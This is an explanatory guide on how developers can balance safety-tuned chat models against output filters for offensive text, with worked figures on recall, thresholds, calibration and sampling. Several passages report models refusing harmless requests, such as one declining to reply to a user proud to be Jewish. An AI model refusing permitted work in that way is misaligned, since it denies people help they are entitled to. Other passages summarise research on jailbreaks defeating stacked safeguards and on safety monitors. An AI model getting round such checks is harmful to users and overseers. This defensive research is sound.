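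Text that a tool returns needs different treatment. An agent that helps a moderator will routinely fetch abusive comments, and a filter that blocks them would make the agent useless. The developer can let the comments in and apply the stricter check to what the agent writes or sends.

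## Setting the threshold and counting what both layers let through

The chance that a user sees an offensive reply is the product of two probabilities:

P(user sees an offensive reply) = P(model writes one) × P(filter misses it | model wrote it)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the tuned model writes an offensive reply once in 10,000 times and the filter misses one in five of those, users see an offensive reply once in every 50,000. The second probability is easy to get wrong because it is the filter's miss rate on this particular model's offensive replies, which can be much higher than its miss rate on offensive text in general.

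### Ten million replies

Suppose a tuned model writes 10 million replies, of which 1,000 are offensive, and an output filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The table gives the results for a filter that catches 80% of the offensive replies and for one that catches 35%.

| | Recall 80% | Recall 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies stopped | 800 | 350 |
| Offensive replies shown | 200 | 650 |
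| Harmless replies stopped | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 3.4% |

Users see more than three times as many offensive replies with the weaker filter, but the number of flags falls only from about 10,800 to 10,350, so a developer who tracks only flags would hardly notice the difference.

Precision is low in both columns because harmless replies outnumber offensive ones by about 10,000 to 1. For half of the flags to be correct at 80% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. Better training lowers precision further because it leaves fewer offensive replies to catch. If the model wrote only 100 offensive replies instead of 1,000, the filter set to 80% recall would stop 80 of them along with the same 10,000 harmless replies, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

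### Recall on the tuned model's own failures

The 35% figure comes from the filter-placement study by Hu and colleagues. The table gives output-filter results from their main test and from ToxicChat, where they used a different filter.

| | Main test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught | 16 of 46 (35%) | 40 of 75 (53%) |
| Flags that were correct | 16 of 120 (13%) | 40 of 230 (17%) |
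| Recall on users' prompts | 94% | 85% |

A filter's recall on other text can be misleading, as the last row shows. In the main test, the same filter with the same cut-off caught 581 of the 618 harmful prompts. A developer who assumed it would catch the same share of harmful replies would have expected about 3 to reach users, but 30 did. The 85% is the ToxicChat filter's recall on that dataset's test prompts, as published in LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card*. With the same recall on GPT-5's replies, the filter would have missed about 11 harmful ones, not 35.

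These recall figures are imprecise because they rest on few harmful replies. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 23% to 49% for the main test and from 42% to 64% for ToxicChat. On the ToxicChat prompts that the filter hadn't been trained on, it caught 15 of 37 harmful replies (41%).

One likely reason for the gap is that the tuned model had already dealt with the most blatant cases. People rated 344 of the 618 harmful prompts as high severity, but only 7 of the 46 harmful replies. The replies were also longer, with a median of 152 words against 17 for the prompts, and the filter is better suited to short text. The study can't separate the two effects.

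Lowering the cut-off helped, but at the low-severity setting the filter flagged 41% of all replies. The researchers also counted low-severity text as harmful for this test, and the filter caught 95 of the 141 harmful replies (67%). At the high-severity setting, it caught none of the seven worst replies, although it may have rated some of them medium.

A probe can lose as much recall when the chat model changes. In one test from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a probe's recall at a 10% false positive rate fell from 99.5% to 61.6% after it was transferred directly to another model. Recalibration raised it only to 76.0%. A developer therefore has to measure recall on offensive replies from the current tuned model, and again after retraining.

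### Why both layers can miss the same replies

Some offensive replies are hard for any system to recognise, such as insinuations that depend on knowing a stereotype. If the annotators who ranked replies for the reward model followed the same guidelines as those who labelled the filter's training data, both layers also inherit any gaps in those guidelines.

The overlap can be even greater when the filter helps to train the model. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using the guard's verdicts as part of the reward for a small chat model. The model's safety score, as measured by a separate guard called WildGuard, rose from about 60 to over 97. If a product then used Qwen3Guard to filter that model's output, the filter would be checking for the kind of reply that training had already made rare.

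An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model would write 1,000 offensive replies before training, and a guard detects 900 of them. Suppose also that training with that guard as the grader eliminates 99% of the replies it detects and none of the others, which leaves 9 + 100 = 109. When the same guard is used as the output filter, it catches 9 of the 109, so its recall has fallen from 90% to about 8% although the guard hasn't changed. A different filter that caught 60% of the 109 would stop about 65.

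Adding a second filter raises the same question of overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that check the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. If each filter misses 20% of offensive replies and their misses are uncorrelated, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Adding the second filter then lowers the miss rate by 8 percentage points, half the reduction it would give if the misses were uncorrelated.

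Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat them, so the failure rates they found don't apply to ordinary offensive text. Their results do show that combining separate measurements can underestimate how much a stack of safeguards lets through. A stack of six let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% predicted from each safeguard's results alone. Much of the correlation between the safeguards' failures, 71% on one chat model and 34% on another, arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place. Filters that work in different ways can therefore still fail on the same cases.

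### A replay of real traffic

Hu and colleagues also replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of Microsoft's production traffic to compare using both filters with using the output filter alone. The counts in brackets were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Both filters | Output filter only |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations blocked | 0.1489% (224) | 0.1143% (172) |
| Harmless prompts that ended in a block | 0.1183% (178) | 0.0931% (140) |
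| Harmful share of the replies shown | 0.0785% (118) | 0.0798% (120) |

Removing the input filter meant 52 fewer blocks, but two more harmful replies got through. On these figures, removing it looks like a good trade for most products.

The number of blocks is reliable because it depends only on what the filters did, but the number of harmful replies is much less certain. Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations, so an automatic grader labelled the replies, and nobody checked its labels. Wrongly labelling just 0.08% of harmless replies as harmful would account for all 120. The grader could also have missed harmful replies, especially subtle ones. Even if the labels were accurate, a difference of two replies would be too small to support a strong conclusion.

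Taken at face value, the labels also imply that the output filter caught at most 59% of the harmful replies (172 of 292). That figure assumes all 172 blocked replies were harmful. Some were presumably blocked by mistake, so the true recall would be lower.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A developer can calculate the best threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a reply is offensive, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless reply, and C_miss the cost of showing an offensive one. Blocking the reply has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, because the block is a mistake only if the reply is harmless. Showing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

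p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. Each cost in the formula is then how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The product should then block a reply even when it is 97% likely to be harmless. Similarly, Elkan points out that a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

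If one miss is again counted as being as bad as 50 needless blocks, a filter with low precision can be worth having. In the example of 10 million replies, the 80% filter prevents 800 misses, equivalent to 40,000 needless blocks, and causes about 10,000. Even the 35% filter prevents harm equivalent to 17,500 needless blocks. But if better training cut the offensive replies to 100, the 80% filter would prevent harm equivalent to only 4,000 needless blocks and still cause about 10,000. The developer should then raise the threshold or find a more precise filter.

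How bad each kind of error is depends on the category and the product. A company might treat a missed threat of violence as 500 times as bad as a needless block, which gives a threshold of 0.2%. For mild profanity in a product for adults, it might use a ratio of 5 to 1, which gives about 17%. The threshold also depends on what the product does with flagged replies. If it rewrites them instead of blocking them, and a needless rewrite is a fifth as bad as a needless block, the 2% threshold falls to about 0.4%.

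Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but a developer can try several plausible ratios between them. If they all lead to similar thresholds, the exact ratio matters little.

#### Comparing whole filters

Yibo Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, applies the same reasoning to the choice between filters, using this formula for the average cost per item:

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

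π is the share of items that are harmful, and λ is the cost of a miss measured in needless blocks. The benchmark has about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, half of them harmful. One general-purpose model, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of the harmful items, but it was the cheapest choice when harmful content was at most 5% of the total. It wrongly flagged only 10% of the harmless items, while a more accurate model flagged 19%.

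Yet 10% is far too high for a well-tuned chat model. If one reply in 10,000 is offensive and a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless block, the expected harm per reply, measured in needless blocks, would be about 0.10 with OLMo, 0.005 with no filter, and 0.002 with the 80% filter from the earlier example. OLMo would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary replies than on the benchmark, which includes harmless items chosen to look alarming. Even so, a filter with a respectable benchmark score can do more harm than good when offensive replies are rare.

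Raising the threshold can greatly reduce recall. In *ExpGuard*, the guard model Aegis-Guard caught 69.4% of harmful replies at a 5% false positive rate, but only 34.0% at 1%. Those replies concerned finance, medicine and law, not offensive text. Even a 1% false positive rate would block 100,000 of every 10 million harmless replies, so a developer needs to know the recall at much lower false positive rates than most benchmarks report.

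### Calibrating the scores

The cost formula requires a real probability, which a filter's score may not be. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, roughly 2% of the replies that score about 0.02 are offensive. All six general-purpose models that Yibo Hu tested were overconfident, meaning their scores were too close to 0 or 1.

A common correction is *temperature scaling*. It converts a score s to z = log(s/(1 − s)), divides by a number T, and converts the result back to a probability:

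corrected score = σ(z / T)

The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. Across the six models, the best values ran from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With T = 3, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.18, so a product with a threshold of 0.02 would block a reply that it would have let through on the raw score.

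Temperature scaling keeps the replies in the same order, so it can't help a filter that ranks harmless replies above offensive ones. It also doesn't help much when nearly all scores are at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard for images and text that reasons before giving its verdict, with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. At a 1% false positive rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, because it had almost no scores between 0 and 1 at which to set a threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard had less reliable confidence estimates, even though they were among the most accurate guards it tested.

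#### Correcting for how rare offensive replies are

A filter calibrated on a benchmark that is half offensive will greatly overestimate the danger in a product where one reply in 10,000 is offensive. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability when the share of positive cases changes from b to b′. The adjustment is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

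new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)]

Suppose the filter gives a reply a score of 0.9, calibrated on the benchmark where half the replies are offensive. On that benchmark, the odds that the reply is offensive are 9 to 1. For a product where one reply in 10,000 is offensive, multiplying those odds by 1/9,999 gives about a 0.09% chance that the reply is offensive. That is well below the 2% threshold, so the product should show the reply.

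A benchmark score of about 0.995 corresponds to a 2% chance that a reply in the product is offensive. A developer who skipped the adjustment and blocked every reply scoring above 0.02 would block replies whose chance of being offensive was as low as about 1 in 490,000.

Elkan's formula holds only if the benchmark and the product differ just in their proportions of offensive replies, and those replies look the same in both. This is doubtful for a tuned model, because training removes the obvious cases first. The adjusted threshold is therefore a starting point. The developer should label replies from the product, count the misses and needless blocks at several thresholds, and choose the threshold that does the least total harm. Elkan recommends a similar approach for classifiers that rank examples well but give poor probabilities.

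### How many replies to check

A test in which nothing goes wrong doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no offensive replies in n random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

If n samples contain no events, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a drug trial finds no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. The same advice applies here, because a labeller who doesn't recognise a slur will mark the sample as clean.

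| Random replies checked, none offensive | Upper limit on the rate | Offensive replies possible in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

Measuring the filter's recall takes even more work, because the sample has to contain offensive replies. If the sample has 100 offensive replies and the filter catches 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall is roughly 72% to 88%. If the model writes one offensive reply in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about a million randomly chosen replies to find those 100.

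Checking only the replies that the filter passed doesn't save work. In the earlier example, the 80% filter leaves 200 offensive replies among nearly 10 million, or one in 50,000. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them will probably find none. By the rule of three, the filter could still have missed as many as 3,000, so with 800 caught, recall could be as low as 21%. Reading the replies that scored just below the threshold will find more misses, but only those that the filter nearly caught.

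#### Finding rare failures with fewer samples

Most safety tests draw one reply per prompt, so they reveal little about failures that happen once in thousands of tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small chat models 313 harmful requests, which concerned misuse such as fraud, not just offensive text. With one reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 replies to each, it had answered 74.0% harmfully at least once.

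Drawing 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so the researchers used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, then sampled from this unsafe version. Each harmful reply x counts towards the estimate with a weight of

P(x in the original model) / P(x in the unsafe model)

If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to write a certain insult, each appearance of the insult counts as one hundredth of a reply. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on toxic stories with a budget of 14,336 samples, compared with more than a million for the direct estimate used as a reference.

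Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's internals and its exact word probabilities, so a company that rents a model from another provider usually can't use it. The method also relies on an automatic judge. When real failures are very rare, the judge's false alarms may outnumber them, so people should read a sample of the replies it labels harmful. Small changes in a prompt's wording could change the risk of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so testing many versions of each prompt matters as much as drawing many replies.

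### Testing the layers separately and together

To learn what each layer contributes, a developer should run the same prompts through the tuned model alone, the filter alone, and both together. Testing the filter alone requires replies from a model without safety training, such as an earlier version of the same chat model. The figures below are invented results for 10,000 difficult prompts.

| Arrangement | Offensive replies shown |
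|---|---|
| Neither layer | 2,000 |
| Filter alone | 200 |
| Tuned model alone | 50 |
| Both layers | 30 |

The filter alone removes 90% of the offensive replies. If it also removed 90% of the tuned model's 50 offensive replies, 5 would remain. But 30 remain, so its recall on those replies is 40%. Without the last row, the developer would underestimate the number of offensive replies that get through both layers by a factor of six.

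The developer can generate the tuned model's replies once with the filter off, save them, and have people label them without seeing the filter's results. Running the filter on the saved replies then gives the filter's recall and false positive rate. Saving the replies matters because the same prompt can produce a different reply next time, even with settings meant to prevent this. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated such a run, 6.3% of the replies differed, and their automatic grader gave a different result in 4.7% of repeated checks.

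The test should also include harmless prompts, to measure how often the model refuses them and how often the filter blocks them. A random sample of real traffic shows how often failures happen in the product, while a set of difficult prompts produces enough failures to study. The developer should report results for the random sample and the difficult set separately, because a combined rate wouldn't accurately describe either one.

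Using the same prompts throughout also makes small differences easier to detect. In Hu and colleagues' main test, 12 harmful replies got past both the input filter and the output filter. The input filter alone let through another 4, and the output filter alone another 18. *McNemar's test* compares the two filters using only these 22 replies, which one filter blocked and the other let through. If the filters were equally safe, each of the 22 would be equally likely to have got past either one, and a split at least as uneven as 4 to 18 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The output filter alone was therefore almost certainly less safe than the input filter alone on these prompts. Between the input filter alone and both filters together, the split was 4 to 0, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

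The last step is to test the complete product, because tests on the saved replies miss problems that arise only when the parts run together. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately and found that at least one caused a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had caused to be refused on its own. Some of these safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, which a simple output filter doesn't do, but a product that adds safety instructions or rewrites messages could have the same problem.

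## How far to rely on the tuned model and how far on the filter

For most offensive text, developers should rely more on the tuned model than on the filter, because a filter alone can remove a bad answer but can't replace it with a good one. The filter is most useful for enforcing rules that change quickly or differ between audiences, and as a second check on the most harmful text.

### The Facebook comparison of 2020

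In the first direct comparison, by Xu and colleagues, the filter did better than the tuned model. They started from BST 2.7B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters and no safety training, and made two versions. One had a safety layer, which they also call a *two-stage* model, in which a classifier screened the conversation. The other had *baked-in* safety, in which the same classifier picked out training examples to edit before the chatbot was trained on them. Both versions responded to offensive text by changing the subject.

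The safety test used 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to goad a chatbot into an offensive reply. Each version wrote the next reply, and three people judged it. In the engagement test, people read pairs of conversations, one with a new version and one with the original chatbot, and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time.

| Version | Replies judged safe | Preferred to the original |
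|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 55.0% | – |
| Baked-in | 75.6% | 46% |
| Two-stage, same classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Two-stage, classifier trained on provoked chatbots | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% |

When both designs used the same classifier, the two-stage design gave 157 safe replies out of 180 and the baked-in design gave 136. With another classifier, the counts were closer, at 151 and 141, and the difference could be chance. The 94.4% result came from a classifier that was also trained on about 5,000 conversations in which people provoked chatbots. The test conversations were similar, so this classifier might do worse on other kinds of conversation.

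None of the preferences in the table differs significantly from 50%, so neither design made the chatbot noticeably duller. Too much filtering did make it noticeably duller. A filter for topics such as politics and religion, used alone, changed the subject in 8% of ordinary replies, and people preferred that version only 37% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also report that baked-in safety cut the share of replies that a classifier flagged from 6% to 0.2%. They tested smaller chatbots, with 400 million parameters, on ordinary Reddit posts rather than deliberate provocation. Chatbots trained on data from which the researchers had removed offensive text were also flagged roughly 6% of the time. Because an automatic classifier scored the replies, the figures partly measure how well the model had learned to avoid being flagged by classifiers. When the researchers baked safety into the larger chatbot,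 its flag rate on Reddit posts fell from 10.0% to 0.9%, but it changed the subject in 66% of its replies, though it almost never did so in friendly conversation.

### Why the 2020 result doesn't settle the question

The baked-in chatbot learned a single evasive response by copying examples. Current reward tuning uses comparisons between many kinds of reply and can penalise needless refusals, so building safety into the model now achieves far more for the same effort.

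Filtering has become harder. The original chatbot gave unsafe replies in 45% of the provoked conversations, and the two-stage design used the shared classifier to remove about 72% of those replies. Today's tuned models answer most hateful prompts harmlessly, so a filter has fewer and subtler offensive replies to catch and more good answers that it might wrongly flag.

Xu and colleagues also never put the baked-in chatbot behind a filter, so their results can't tell a developer what the pair would achieve.

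Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, assigned new users of the Chai chat app to different versions of a small model and counted how many came back after 30 days. Training on users' suggested edits raised retention by 27.6% over the baseline. Training only on the edits that passed a moderation filter raised it by 20.6%. Combining the model trained on all the edits with a filter that rejected unsafe messages gave the largest increase, 34.5%.

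This result doesn't clearly favour filtering, because the safely trained model also had fewer examples to learn from. Lu and colleagues work for the company that runs the app, and they give no group sizes or margins of error. Their result is some evidence that a filter needn't drive users away, but it shows little else.

### The case for the tuned model

The main argument for relying on the model is that it has access to the whole conversation when it writes, so it can distinguish a villain's line in a story from an insult aimed at the user.

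A filter can also read the earlier turns of a conversation, though this takes more computing power. Xu and colleagues trained one classifier with those turns and one without. On conversations in which people tried to provoke offensive replies, the classifier with the earlier turns had an F1 score of 80.8 and the other 78.3, so the extra context helped only a little. Classifiers that had never been trained on such conversations scored about 61. A filter with much less computing power than the chat model still can't be relied on to recognise everything the model can express, such as an insult in code.

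A hostile user can also learn a particular chatbot's weaknesses as the conversation goes on. In the same study, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message, which the researchers attributed to this learning. A filter that judges each reply separately may be harder to defeat through repeated attempts.

The tuned model can also decline gracefully. Research that Xu and colleagues review found that people consider different responses appropriate to different kinds of sexual harassment, and a tuned model can choose among those responses instead of giving a fixed block message.

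But training alone doesn't make a refusal graceful. Xu and colleagues trained one version of their model to always give the same vague apology, and people preferred it to the original only 40% of the time, a significant loss. A version trained to change the subject did better. Hu and colleagues showed that a product can also get a considerate refusal by rewriting flagged replies. And when a tuned model declines too often, the developer has no threshold to adjust.

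Relying on the model also avoids an extra stage that can slow the product or break down. This matters most for a small team that would otherwise send every reply to another company's filter, and less for a company that runs its own model, since a probe adds little work. However, the extra training can make the model refuse harmless requests.

The last argument concerns models that a developer releases for anyone to download. A user can leave out the filter, but the safety training stays in the weights. Later fine-tuning can weaken that training, however. One of the small baked-in chatbots had a flag rate of 0.05% after its first stage of training. Fine-tuning it on friendly conversations, without any of the safety examples, raised the rate to 13.2%. Part of the lost safety was only a habit of changing the subject at every opportunity, but the rate rose without anyone trying to make the chatbot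 offensive. Anyone who adapts a downloaded model therefore needs to include safety examples and test it again.

### The case for the filter

A developer can improve a filter without changing the chat model. In the 2020 results, replacing the classifier while keeping the same chatbot raised the share of safe replies from 87.2% to 94.4%.

Developers who use a provider's filter don't control its updates, however. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for its cloud customers, Google doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released, so a customer who wants the newer filter has to move to a newer model. OpenAI, by contrast, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so developers may need to recalibrate their thresholds. Only developers who run their own filter get the full benefit of quick updates.

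A filter can also have different settings for different customers. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to its Gemini developer interface, gives the example of a video game whose makers might accept more dangerous content in the dialogue. The same approach could give children a stricter filter than adults.

A filter can add restrictions to a model but can't remove the ones it was trained to follow. A company that publishes adult fiction can switch the filter off and still get a model that declines to write explicit scenes. If the same model also has to serve a children's product, the developer should train it to the most permissive rule that any legitimate customer needs, then add restrictions for the others. The children's product then depends more on its filter and system prompt, so it needs its own test.

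Another advantage of a filter is that it can be audited without access to the chat model. A reviewer can run the filter on thousands of saved replies, repeat the test after every update, and compare the filter with a competitor's. But the audit is useful only if the saved replies come from the tuned model the filter will be used with.

A separate filter's strongest advantage may be that it has its own rules, which don't change when someone edits the chat model's system prompt. A careless edit can undo much of the model's training, as when xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025 after a change to its instructions.

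Sample code in Google's cloud guide gives Gemini the system prompt "Be as mean as possible" and a user request for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. With every filter at its strictest setting, the harassment filter gives the reply a probability score of 0.72 and blocks it.

The sample also shows the weakness of the argument. The filter blocked a harmless joke about the universe, although Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual. The filter also keeps running when a developer changes the system prompt, but the new prompt changes the kind of text it has to judge, so error rates measured under the old prompt may no longer apply.

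### How much models differ without a filter

How strict a filter should be depends on the model behind it. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 downloadable models with no filter. Its largest test used ToxiGen, roughly 250,000 machine-written prompts about 13 groups of people, half hateful and half harmless. Another language model sorted the replies into refusals, safe answers and harmful answers.

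The first two columns of figures below are their results. The last shows what share of the harmful answers a filter would have to catch if a product allowed 5 of them per 10,000 hateful prompts, or 0.05%. The formula is

recall needed = 1 − allowed rate / model's own rate

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Hateful prompts answered harmfully | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.32% | 0.01% | None |
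| Llama-3-8B | 17.08% | 0.05% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.93% | 0.22% | 77% |
| Jais-7B | 31.44% | 2.38% | 98% |
| Airavata-7B | 50.04% | 4.22% | 99% |

A filter could make DeepSeek-R1-7B acceptable under this rule. For Jais and Airavata, the filter would have to be almost perfect, and the models would still refuse a third or a half of harmless prompts about these groups. A developer should replace such a model rather than filter it. However, the test was in English, and many users in the regions Jais and Airavata come from would write in other languages.

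Llama-3-8B meets this ceiling without a filter, but it refuses about one in six harmless prompts. When one user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, the model declined to respond because the reply might seem discriminatory.

Refusing more doesn't reliably make a model safer. On OR-Bench, a test that covers many kinds of harm, needless refusals and harmful answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the harmful prompts on OR-Bench, but only 0.22% of the hateful prompts in ToxiGen. The two tests differ in more than their topics, but a developer who set this model's filter using a single overall safety score could easily make it too strict for hate speech and too lax for something else.

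The recall figures depend on how accurately the judge identifies harmful answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found harmful answers to 0.11% of the hateful prompts, and a second found them for 1.12%. The filter would need to catch 55% of the harmful answers by the first count and 96% by the second. The judges agreed closely about refusals, so the evidence on over-refusal is much firmer.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but their figures support this mainly for Airavata, which gave harmful answers to 9.0% of hateful prompts about mental disability. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers less often for that group than for any other. The share of harmless ToxiGen prompts refused ranged from 17% for Llama-3-8B to 2% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, although they describe behaviour as stable within a model family. A developer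 should test the exact version it plans to use with prompts about every group its policy protects.

The audit dates from May 2026 but covers older models, including Llama 2 to 3.3 and Qwen 1.5 to 2.5, and no commercial models such as GPT or Claude. Its rates show how widely tuned models can differ, but they don't describe the best models on sale now.

### What the large developers document in 2026

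The big AI companies divide the work between the tuned model and the filter quite differently. The table shows what each company provides by default to developers who use its models in their own products.

| Company | External filter for offensive text | Default | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scores for hate, harassment, sexual content and violence | No scores unless requested, and no automatic blocking | Everything, since the customer's code does the blocking |
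| Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* | No separate category for hate, harassment or sexual content | Classifiers can decline requests | Which other model tries a declined request |
| Google | Hate, harassment, sexual and dangerous content | Off since Gemini 2.5 | The threshold for each category |
| Microsoft | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | On for prompts and replies, at medium severity | The thresholds, but switching a filter off needs approval |
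| Meta (Llama models) | None in the downloaded weights | None | Whoever runs the model can add Llama Guard or another filter |

Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, so whether a developer gets automatic blocking depends on which company it buys access from. When a reply is streamed, OpenAI's scores arrive only after the model has finished, too late to protect a user who is reading along.

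Google says its adjustable filters are off by default "due to the model's inherent safety". This can be sensible, because a filter may do more harm than good when offensive replies are very rare. But Google's guide gives no failure rates to support the default, so a developer has to measure how often the model fails before accepting it.

Customers who switch the filters on should check which scores the filters use. The Gemini interface blocks text based on the probability that it is unsafe, not how severe it is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although the second is more severe. Google's cloud interface uses both probability and severity by default, but the settings page in its cloud console uses only probability. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, built-in protections against severe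 harms, such as child exploitation, stay on regardless of what the customer chooses.

Anthropic's guide lists four areas in which its classifiers can decline a request: cyberattacks, biology, building competing AI models, and extracting Claude's private reasoning. A fifth category, "general_harms", covers the rest of Anthropic's usage policy. Hate speech might fall under it, but the guide doesn't specify how much offensive text the classifiers check and how much Anthropic leaves to training. Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. General harms isn't one of them, which hints that false positives are more common there but doesn't show how common.

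For some categories of declined request, Anthropic lets a less capable model try to answer. This makes sense for dangerous technical knowledge, which a weaker model may lack, but would make less sense for hate speech, since a weak model can write a slur as easily as a strong one.

Microsoft publishes the most detailed filter definitions, and they show how the filter can conflict with the tuned model. Its medium severity level for violence includes historical references to the Holocaust that don't endorse or glorify it. If that definition is taken literally, the default filter would block a summary of a historical persecution that a well-trained model should provide. A slur quoted in a dictionary counts as low severity and passes. To find such conflicts before release, developers should run their behaviour policy's examples of acceptable answers through the filter.

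In one overview, Microsoft calls its content filter's "low" threshold the least restrictive, although that setting flags the most content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to use a mode that labels text without blocking it, which would be useful for testing. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

These guides are for developers, and none of them describes the filters in the companies' consumer apps. Their defaults therefore aren't evidence of how the Gemini, Claude or Copilot apps handle offensive text. Likewise, the lack of a filter in Meta's downloaded weights isn't evidence of how Meta's own chat products handle it.

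Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and will give all users less detail about past mass attacks. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence. These rules concern dangerous information more than offensive text, but they confirm that a consumer app can vary its limits by age. Constantin doesn't report whether OpenAI will enforce them through training, a filter or both.

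### The risks of leaning on one layer

A team that has a filter may be tempted to put less effort into training. Some relaxation looks harmless on paper. If a filter catches a share r of offensive replies, the model could write

1 / (1 − r)

times as many of them before users saw more than they would with no filter. At 80% recall, that is five times as many.

Using a filter's recall on prompts instead of replies can greatly overstate how far a team can relax the model's training. The Azure filter in Hu and colleagues' study caught 94% of harmful prompts, which would suggest that the model could write about 17 times as many harmful replies without more reaching users than if there were no filter. But it caught 35% of harmful replies, which allows only about 1.5 times as many. Laxer training would probably produce cruder replies that the filter catches more easily, so the true multiple might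 be somewhat higher, but a team can't know this in advance.

OpenAI relied on an external safeguard when it released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the model's lower score on sexual content. That may have been reasonable for one category, but doing it habitually would let the tuned model get a little worse with each release while the complete product still passed its tests. A developer can prevent this by testing the model with the filter switched off and refusing to release it if its offensive replies exceed a set limit. This limit also protects users when the filter fails.

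Making both layers strict has its own cost, because their needless refusals add up. If the model refuses a share a of harmless requests, and the filter blocks a share b of the rest, the total is

a + (1 − a) × b

Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen. If a filter then blocked 5% of the remaining conversations, 13.2% in total would be refused or blocked. The model refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people, and the same filter would raise that to 20.5%. The total could be higher still, since filters also tend to make more mistakes on text about minority groups. Users from those groups would then have the worst experience of the product, even though its rules exist partly to protect them.

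The developer should find out whether the filter or the model causes most of the needless refusals in each category. If the filter does, the developer can raise its threshold in minutes. If the model does, loosening the filter won't fix them, and the developer has to change the reward or choose another model.

### Which layer should enforce which rule

The table is for developers who can train the model. A developer who rents a model should first look for one that already follows the "reward" rules, and can then put some of those rules into the system prompt.

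| Kind of rule | Enforce through | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions that quote or discuss hateful material | Reward | A filter can block a good answer but can't write one |
| Decline politely and offer an alternative | Reward | The right wording depends on what the user asked |
| Limit mild insults, dark humour and villains' dialogue | Reward, with the filter loose or off | Context decides most cases, and a miss does little harm |
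| Never print certain words | Filter | A word list stops every exact match, while training only makes the words rarer |
| Stop a newly coined slur | Filter now, reward at the next training run | The developer can update its own filter the same day |
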